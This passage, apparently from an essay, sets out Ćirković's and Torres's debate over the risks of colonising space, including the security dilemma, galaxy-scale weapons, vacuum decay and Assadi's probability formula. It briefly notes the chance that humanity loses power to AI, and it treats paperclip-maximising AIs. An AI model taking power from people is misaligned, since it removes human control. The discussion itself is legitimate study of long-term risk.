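This answers only part of the case. Two colonies can be caught in the security dilemma without any aggressive instinct, as long as each cares about surviving and can't verify what the other intends. Moving to digital form wouldn't end natural selection either, because digital minds can also meet its three conditions. Ćirković relies on natural selection later in the reply, when he compares an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible with one that wants to make as many spaceships. He says the second would leave more progeny and fill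 the universe with its values, and he means this to show that absurd goals would die out. But if selection favours the spaceship builders, it can also favour colonies that seize their neighbours' systems, whenever doing so leaves them with more progeny.

Ćirković has the better argument about the weapons. Torres mentioned super-weapons, and the longer article referred to weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and the stars would take tens of millions of years to disperse. Torres also raised the possibility that the vacuum of space is only "metastable", so that a powerful particle accelerator could trigger a collapse spreading at the speed of light. Ćirković calls this pure speculation, because physicists lack the theory needed to settle the question.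 If it is possible, protection would require control over every colony rather than defence or distance.

Ćirković also argued that the case against colonising space applies to Earth too. If diversity leads to war, it should do so sooner on Earth, where enemies live close together and people will also redesign their minds. Anyone who accepts Torres's reasoning would then have to suppress diversity at home, by force if necessary, which Ćirković thought worse than the danger. Torres could answer that a government on Earth can respond to a conflict within hours, whereas one spread over thousands of light years cannot. That would be a reason to ban distant colonies, but it does little to justify a ban on settling Mars, where Ćirković thought Torres's warnings were weakest.

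### How likely is control of some kind?

Assadi combines the three ways out in a formula. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of them, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier ways of preventing competition have failed. Someone who gives each failure even odds gets a minimum of 12.5 per cent. A minimum of one in 1,000 requires 90 per cent confidence that each way would work, even given that the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could be higher, since a world government might collapse or choose not to interfere. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first, so Assadi multiplies the result by the chance that neither happens.

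An expansion by probes that all kept the same goals would count as coordination, so the formula does not include error correction as a separate way to prevent competition. A builder who trusted error correction would still greatly lower the second probability.

Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point, which the formula omits, that the same problem arises again whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A civilisation that had kept its own colonies in order for a million years would then have a neighbour that had never agreed to its rules.
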